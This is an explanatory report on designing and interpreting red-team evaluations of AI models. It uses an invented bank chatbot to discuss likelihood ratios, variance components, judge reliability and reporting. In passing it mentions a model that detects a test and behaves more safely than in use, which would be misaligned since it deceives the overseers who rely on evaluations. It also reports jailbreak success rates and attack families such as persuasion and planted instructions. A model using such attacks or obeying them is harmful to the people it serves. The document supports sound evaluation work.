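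R1 is now outdated, but a later test suggests that DeepSeek's safeguards are still weak. In *Security Stress Test*, the research organisation FAR.AI reports success rates of 98% to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every area it tested, including cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged. The target and attacks differed from those in Cisco's study, so this isn't a replication.

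### The most that a clean result can prove

It is harder for a small study to show that a system is safe than to show that it is unsafe. Kaur derives an upper limit on how much evidence of safety a study can provide, even if it finds no failures.

The calculation compares two hypotheses about the target, an elevated harm rate $p_u$ and an acceptable one $p_s$. The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the earlier odds that the risk is elevated by this ratio gives the new odds. For a clean result on $n$ independent prompts, the ratio is

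$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

Suppose a developer wants to show that it has halved a model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. If none of AdvBench's 520 prompts produces a harmful response, the likelihood ratio of the 1% rate to the 0.5% rate is 0.073. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the 1% rate a probability of 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%.

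Zero harms is the result most favourable to safety that a test of 520 prompts can produce, so the value is a ceiling. Regrouping or relabelling the same results can't raise it. Kaur measures the strength of evidence in *bits*, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The clean result provides 3.8 bits of evidence in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

If exactly one of the $n$ responses is harmful, the ratio becomes

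$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{p_u}{p_s}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The first factor comes from the harmful response and raises the odds of elevated risk, while the second comes from the $n-1$ harmless ones and lowers them. When the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, a clean result and a single failure carry equal evidence in opposite directions at

$$p_u \approx \frac{\ln 2}{n}.$$

This *crossing rate* is 0.13% for 520 prompts and 1.7% for the bank's 40 objectives. A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result below this rate, and weaker evidence above it.

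Kaur uses the crossing rate to defend benchmarks against critics who think a clean result is nearly worthless. The defence is sound, but one comparison is easy to misread. At 1%, according to the paper, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of one observed harm. But at that rate the elevated hypothesis predicts about five harmful responses and the acceptable one predicts two or three, so finding only one is also evidence for safety. Kaur notes that a single harm switches from evidence against safety to evidence for it at twice the crossing rate. The clean result therefore outweighs a harm that is evidence against safety only between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

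One failure can still refute a claim of impossibility. If the claim is that the assistant *cannot* leak a balance, one confirmed leak disproves it at any sample size. Both hypotheses here allow some harm, however, so a single failure is compatible with either.

The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. If launching an unsafe system is $L$ times as bad as an unnecessary delay, it makes sense to launch only when the odds of elevated risk are at most $1/L$. Kaur considers a regulator who sets $L$ at 100 and starts from even odds. A clean result then needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01, which takes 915 prompts if the elevated rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. With 40 clean objectives, the bank could meet that standard only if it were deciding between rates of about 20% and 10%.

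### Campaigns that separate safe systems from unsafe ones

A better attack can provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. Kaur applies the same calculation to whole attack campaigns, in which a team or a program keeps adapting until it succeeds or gives up. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the campaign succeeds against a system with elevated risk, and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one, which can still fail sometimes. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. The strength of the evidence depends on *discrimination*, the gap between the two probabilities.

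| $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Campaigns, all failing | Likelihood ratio | Evidence for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.17 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.13 | 2.92 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Any number | 1 | 0 bits |

In the first row, one failed campaign cuts the odds of elevated risk to a ninth of their previous value. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide as much evidence that a harm rate was 0.05% and not 0.1%. The campaign in the second row is just as good at breaking unsafe systems, but it also breaks most acceptable ones. Five failures in a row from such campaigns would provide slightly less evidence than the single failure in the first row.

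Successes follow the same pattern. A success multiplies the odds of elevated risk by $q_1/q_0$, which is 9 for the first campaign but only 1.06 for the second. In practice, a success can easily be as uninformative as in the second campaign. Participants in the Arena broke even the most robust model in 13 scenarios, so a campaign that counted any break as a success would succeed against almost every model. It would prove that each one can fail, but it would not help the bank choose between them.

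### Can the bank measure those two probabilities?

Kaur's 0.9, 0.1 and 0.85 are illustrations, not measurements from real campaigns. To estimate $q_1$, the bank needs a *positive control*, a system it already knows is vulnerable. It could copy its assistant, remove the rule that customers must prove their identity, and ask the team to attack the copy without mentioning the change. If the team can't break the copy, the team's failure to break the real assistant is weak evidence of safety. According to Kaur, AI developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against these models.

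The control may also make the team look better than it is. A planted flaw can be easier to find than a natural one, and a model that detects a test may behave more safely than it would in use. In either case, the measured $q_1$ would be too high for the real target, and a clean result would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Estimating $q_0$ is even harder because it requires a system that the bank already knows is acceptable, and the bank may be running the test because it has no such system. Kaur suggests using an upper bound for $q_0$, which gives a lower bound on the evidence. If $q_1$ is 0.9 and the bank is confident that $q_0$ is at most 0.5, a failed campaign provides at least 2.3 bits of evidence.

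Both estimates also need to be based on enough campaigns. Suppose the team attacks a vulnerable control 10 times and succeeds 9 times, then attacks an acceptable system 10 times and succeeds once. These results match the 0.9 and 0.1 in the table, but the 95% Wilson intervals run from 60% to 98% and from 2% to 40%. If the true rates were 60% and 40%, a failed campaign would provide 0.6 bits instead of 3.17. The bank would have paid for 20 campaigns to interpret the next one and still wouldn't know how much evidence it provided. A discriminating campaign therefore saves much less than the comparison with 4,400 prompts suggests, unless the bank can reuse the calibration for many later tests.

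Evaluators can also easily overcount trials. A tester who sends a hundred messages, each based on the previous reply, has run one campaign. Counting it as a hundred trials would turn 3.17 bits into 317. Kaur calls this the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the method in its own favour. A second trial requires starting again with a different tester or random seed, and without notes from the first.

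The same rule applies to the bank's own study. If its testers started afresh on every objective, the bank can reasonably treat the 40 attempts as separate trials. But if one tester refined a single script while working down the list, the 40 failures could be closer to one failed trial.

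## How should a limited testing budget be spread and reported?

Suppose the bank can pay for 400 attempts instead of 40. The team could write 400 objectives, repeat the original 40 ten times each, or try several attack methods in several deployments. The first two plans would hardly help the bank learn how well its model resists attacks in general.

*Generalizability theory* gives a way to compare such plans. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for measurements such as exam marks, which depend partly on which questions were asked and who marked the paper. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, treats a test as a sample from all the items, judges and occasions that the tester might have used. The theory divides the variation in results among these sources, which in red teaming are the objectives, attack methods, domains, judges and repeats. Each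 source's share of the error shrinks only when the team samples more of that source, so testing more objectives can't make up for trying only one attack method.

### Dividing up the variance

In a *crossed* design, the team tries every attack method on every objective in every domain. Let $n_o$, $n_a$ and $n_d$ be the numbers of objectives, attack methods and domains, and $N$ the total number of runs. $V_o$, $V_a$ and $V_d$ measure how much the success rate varies from one objective, attack method or domain to the next, and $V_e$ is the remaining variation between runs. The variance of the overall success rate is then approximately

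$$\text{Var} = \frac{V_o}{n_o} + \frac{V_a}{n_a} + \frac{V_d}{n_d} + \frac{V_e}{N},$$

and its square root is the standard error. This simplified formula leaves out interactions, such as an attack that works unusually well in one domain, and it assumes that the judge makes no mistakes.

Take the invented values $V_o = 0.04$, $V_a = 0.03$, $V_d = 0.01$ and $V_e = 0.10$. With 40 objectives, one attack method, one domain and ten repeats, the variance is

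$$\frac{0.04}{40} + \frac{0.03}{1} + \frac{0.01}{1} + \frac{0.10}{400} = 0.041,$$

which gives a standard error of 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

| Objectives | Attack methods | Domains | Repeats | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 400 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 400 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 | 0.16 |

Writing ten times as many objectives barely changes the standard error, because the single attack method and single domain account for 97% of the variance in the first row. Spreading the same 400 runs over five methods and four domains halves the standard error. Even 40 runs spread over two methods and two domains give a smaller standard error than 400 runs with one method and one domain.

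A standard error of 10 points is still large, so a claim about attacks and domains in general takes a lot of testing to support. The bank could instead make a narrower claim about how this one method performs in customer support. $V_a$ and $V_d$ would then no longer contribute to the standard error, which would be 3.5 points for the plan in the first row. Writing 400 objectives would then be worthwhile, because it would reduce the error to 1.9 points.

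Leaving out interactions makes the narrow plans look better than they are. In the Arena, the most successful strategies differed between tool use, coding and computer use, which is an interaction between attack and domain. Including this interaction would add a term $V_{ad}/(n_a n_d)$ to the formula. If $V_{ad}$ were 0.02, the standard error would rise to 25 points in the first row, but only from 10 to 11 in the third.

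### Attempts are cheap, attack families are not

The table gives every run the same cost, but developing a new attack family can take days, while running it once more may cost pennies. If each extra objective, attack family or domain has a fixed cost $c_k$ and runs cost almost nothing, the best number of each is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{V_k/c_k}$.

Say the team has 30 working days. An objective takes a quarter of a day to write and check, and an attack family or a domain takes five days to set up. With the same invented variances, the rule gives about 17 objectives, 3.3 attack families and 1.9 domains. Adjusting these to 20, 3 and 2 uses exactly 30 days and gives a standard error of 13 points from 120 attempts. If the team set up one family and one domain and spent the other 20 days writing and checking 80 objectives, the standard error would be 20 points.

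### When the average is the wrong target

The formula treats attack methods as a random sample, but teams pick methods they know, and there is no complete list of attacks to sample from. It also estimates the average success rate across methods, although the worst case may matter more for security. Spreading attempts evenly wastes some of them on methods that a competent attacker would soon abandon.

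If the worst case matters most, the team should test in two stages. It could first screen five dissimilar attack families on 20 objectives each, which takes 100 attempts. It would use the other 300 attempts on the strongest one or two families, revising them against the target and then testing them on new objectives. The team would report the strongest attack's success rate as the main result, alongside the other families' rates.

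The attack is now a deliberate choice, so $V_a$ no longer belongs in the standard error, and the number of objectives matters again. But the result is only an estimate for the strongest attack the team found.

Screening can also pick the wrong family. If one family's true success rate is 30% and another's is 20%, and each gets 20 independent attempts, the weaker one will score higher nearly one time in five. Taking two families into the second stage reduces that risk.

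A fair screening gives each attack family similar resources. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or at the same success rate, because most papers report only the setting that makes their attack look best.

The bank should probably use the two-stage design to decide whether to launch. An average over a fixed set of attacks is more useful for checking whether a new version of the assistant is weaker overall.

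### Where the variance came from in one safety benchmark

Solomon Messing measured some of these components for AILuminate, a safety benchmark, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026). Four AI models responded to 36 prompts, which gave 141 usable items, each a prompt and one model's response. Three judge models then decided whether each response was safe, using five wordings of the judging instructions and three temperatures, with eight repeats.

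| Source of variation | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Some judges being stricter than others overall | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording | 12.4% |
| The wording itself | Under 0.5% |

The three sources that involve judges make up 73% of the variance. Given these shares, doubling the number of items would remove about 19% of the variance, and doubling the number of similar judges would remove about 36%. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full experiment would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

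The paper's supplement gives different advice. It attributes 44% of the variation in single verdicts to judges disagreeing about particular items. It ranks adding items first and projects that doubling them would cut variance by 39%. Its formula omits the term for differences in how strict judges are overall. That makes sense if the bank cares only about those three judges' verdicts, but the bank needs the term if it wants a result that other judges would also reach.

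The study varied judges and instructions but not attack methods or deployment domains, so it provides no estimate of $V_a$ or $V_d$. Its items also came from only 36 prompts. For a study as small as the bank's, money is still better spent on reading the transcripts than on adding model judges.

Messing recommends a small pilot to find the main source of error, and describes the method as a "diagnostic tool rather than a mechanical rule". In a separate test on political ideology ratings, a $16 pilot ranked the main sources in the same order as the $75 full experiment, but it underestimated the variance by about a quarter for one of the two rating formats.

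A pilot is much less useful for measuring variation between attack families, because it will include so few. Under the usual normal assumptions, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from two families runs from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times the estimate. With five families, it still runs from about a third of the estimate to about eight times the estimate. Testing two families can show that a result depends on the attack, but not how much attacks differ in general.

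### Judges and comparisons

When the bank compares two assistants, a hard set of objectives lowers both rates, but a judge that grades one assistant's style more harshly biases the comparison.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this kind of error using 350,000 verdicts on ordinary answers, with no attacks involved. Reliability here means the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences between systems. If $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance due to those differences and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ the variance due to judges favouring different systems, then with one judge and unlimited items, reliability approaches

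$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}.$$

This limit doesn't depend on the number of items. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the limit was 0.60 across all nine judges in the study and 0.798 across the six current ones. Reaching the conventional target of 0.8 took five of the current judges.

The limit depends on how the judges score. When they compared two answers side by side instead of rating each from 0 to 5, the limit rose to 0.986, so one judge was enough. But the answer they saw first won 8.6 percentage points more often, so each pair needs judging in both orders. Anand did not test the format red teams usually use, a yes-or-no verdict on a single response.

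### A plan for the bank

The bank can turn all this into a procedure.

1. State the claim first. "The support assistant lets dishonest customers achieve more than 5% of objectives" calls for different tests from "this model is safe for the bank to use". If the claim covers only customer support, the bank can skip a second domain and spend the money on more attack families.

2. Stratify the objectives by listing the kinds of harm, such as leaked data, waived fees and fraudulent transfers, and writing several objectives for each. This makes it harder to miss a whole category. It doesn't give a precise rate for each one, because a clean result on five transfer objectives has a 95% upper bound of 45%.

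3. Cross at least two unlike attack families with two domains. Persuasion over several messages and instructions planted in documents are unlike, whereas two styles of role-play may exploit the same weakness. If the team used persuasion only in customer support and planted instructions only in coding, it couldn't tell the effect of the attack from the effect of the domain. Not every objective fits both. Leaking customer data can work as an objective for either assistant, but a coding assistant with no access to payments can't make a transfer. The team should compare domains on the shared objectives and report the others separately.

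4. Hold some objectives back. The team develops its attacks on one set and measures the success rate on another, with every kind of harm in both. Otherwise the rate may reflect how well the team tuned its attacks to particular objectives.

5. Include a positive control, such as a copy of the assistant with a known flaw.

6. Log every attempt, including failures and trial runs, with the time, model version, settings and full response. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated judgments at first came back as exact copies, because the software between the researchers and the models was returning stored responses. The judges would have looked perfectly consistent if the logs hadn't recorded an identifier for each response.

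7. Fix the analysis in advance, including the counting rule, the judge, the number of attempts and the result that would stop the launch. Suppose a supplier runs a 40-objective test four times, with new objectives each time, and publishes only the lowest rate. If the true rate is 15%, the published one will be about 9% on average.

The log should include test settings because small changes to them can greatly affect the results. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable set-ups, varying details such as message format and model compression. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and removing the system prompt reduced it to 47%. A team that doesn't record its set-up therefore leaves out a possible explanation for a difference of 38 percentage points.

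### Why researchers don't already do this

Beyer and colleagues also ask researchers to use full datasets or fixed subsets, use more than one judge, and manually check perhaps 100 responses for any new attack or defence. They want developers of defences to also report how often the system refuses harmless requests. This matters because an assistant that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% but is useless to customers.

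They say researchers fall short of this mainly because the tests need so much computing. With its usual settings, the GCG attack runs the target model 256,000 times for a single harmful prompt, so a set of 400 prompts would take over 100 million runs. Requiring larger datasets, they argue, would shut out researchers with small budgets and slow down everyone else. They add that shared software could remove some of the inconsistencies, but researchers often find it inflexible or unreliable, and universities give little credit for maintaining it.

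They also accept that a small set is enough when the effect is large, citing attacks tailored to each model that reached very high success rates on only 50 prompts. The computing argument is weaker for a study like the bank's, where the expensive parts are writing attacks and reading transcripts. It also doesn't justify poor records, since recording the settings takes almost no effort.

### What to report

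Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, to be filled in for each kind of harm and each model. It is meant for tests that find no failures, but much of it also applies to the bank's study:

| Field | Entry for the invented bank study |
|---|---|
| Harm category and threat model | Account data and fees; a dishonest customer using the chat |
| Elicitation procedure | One multi-turn attack method |
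| Trial unit | One attempt on one objective |
| Trials and successes | 40 and 6 |
| Attempts per objective | 1 |
| Correlation between related trials | Not estimated |
| 95% Wilson interval | 7.1% to 29.1% |
| Success rate against a positive control | Not measured |
| Success rate of held-out attack families | Not measured |

"Not measured" is a useful entry because it stops readers from assuming the team ran a check when it didn't. The template has no field for the judge, so the bank should add one, along with fields for the target's exact version and settings.

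Another field is for the strongest claim that the result supports. Kaur ranks these claims by the number of clean trials they require. If a harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 138 clean trials halve the odds that it is 1%, and 458 reduce those odds by a factor of ten. With 40 clean trials, the bank could claim only an upper bound on the rate, which any number of clean trials gives.

Published reports often lack much simpler information. In the nine developer disclosures, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. Anand audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four included information on whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

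### Three ways to word the bank's result

Suppose two people have confirmed the bank's six successes, and the limit for launching is still a 5% failure rate. An overclaimed conclusion might read:

> Independent red teaming found that the bank's AI is 85% secure. It resists most attacks and is ready for use across the business.

The study tested one attack method on one assistant, so "the bank's AI" and "most attacks" are both far too broad. The recommendation also contradicts the bank's own limit.

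The evidence supports a longer and more specific conclusion:

> The team attacked the customer-support assistant, in the version and settings listed below, with one multi-turn persuasion method. It made one attempt on each of 40 objectives involving account data and fees. Six succeeded, and two readers confirmed them. The 95% interval for the success rate on similar objectives is 7% to 29%, assuming the 40 are independent and representative. The whole interval is above the bank's limit of 5%, so the assistant should not launch in its present form. After the supplier fixes the six failures, the team should retest with new objectives and at least one attack family that the supplier has not trained against. The study did not cover fraudulent transfers, instructions planted in documents, or the coding assistant.

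This version gives a manager a decision and a reason for it. The study's limits don't weaken the case for delay, though they would matter if the bank wanted to approve the assistant.

A nervous team might write this instead:

> Some attacks succeeded in testing. Because the sample was small and AI systems are unpredictable, we cannot draw any conclusions about the assistant's security.

This paragraph misstates what the study found, though it isn't overconfident. The team has six confirmed cases in which the assistant broke the bank's rules, but a manager who read only this paragraph might still launch the assistant.
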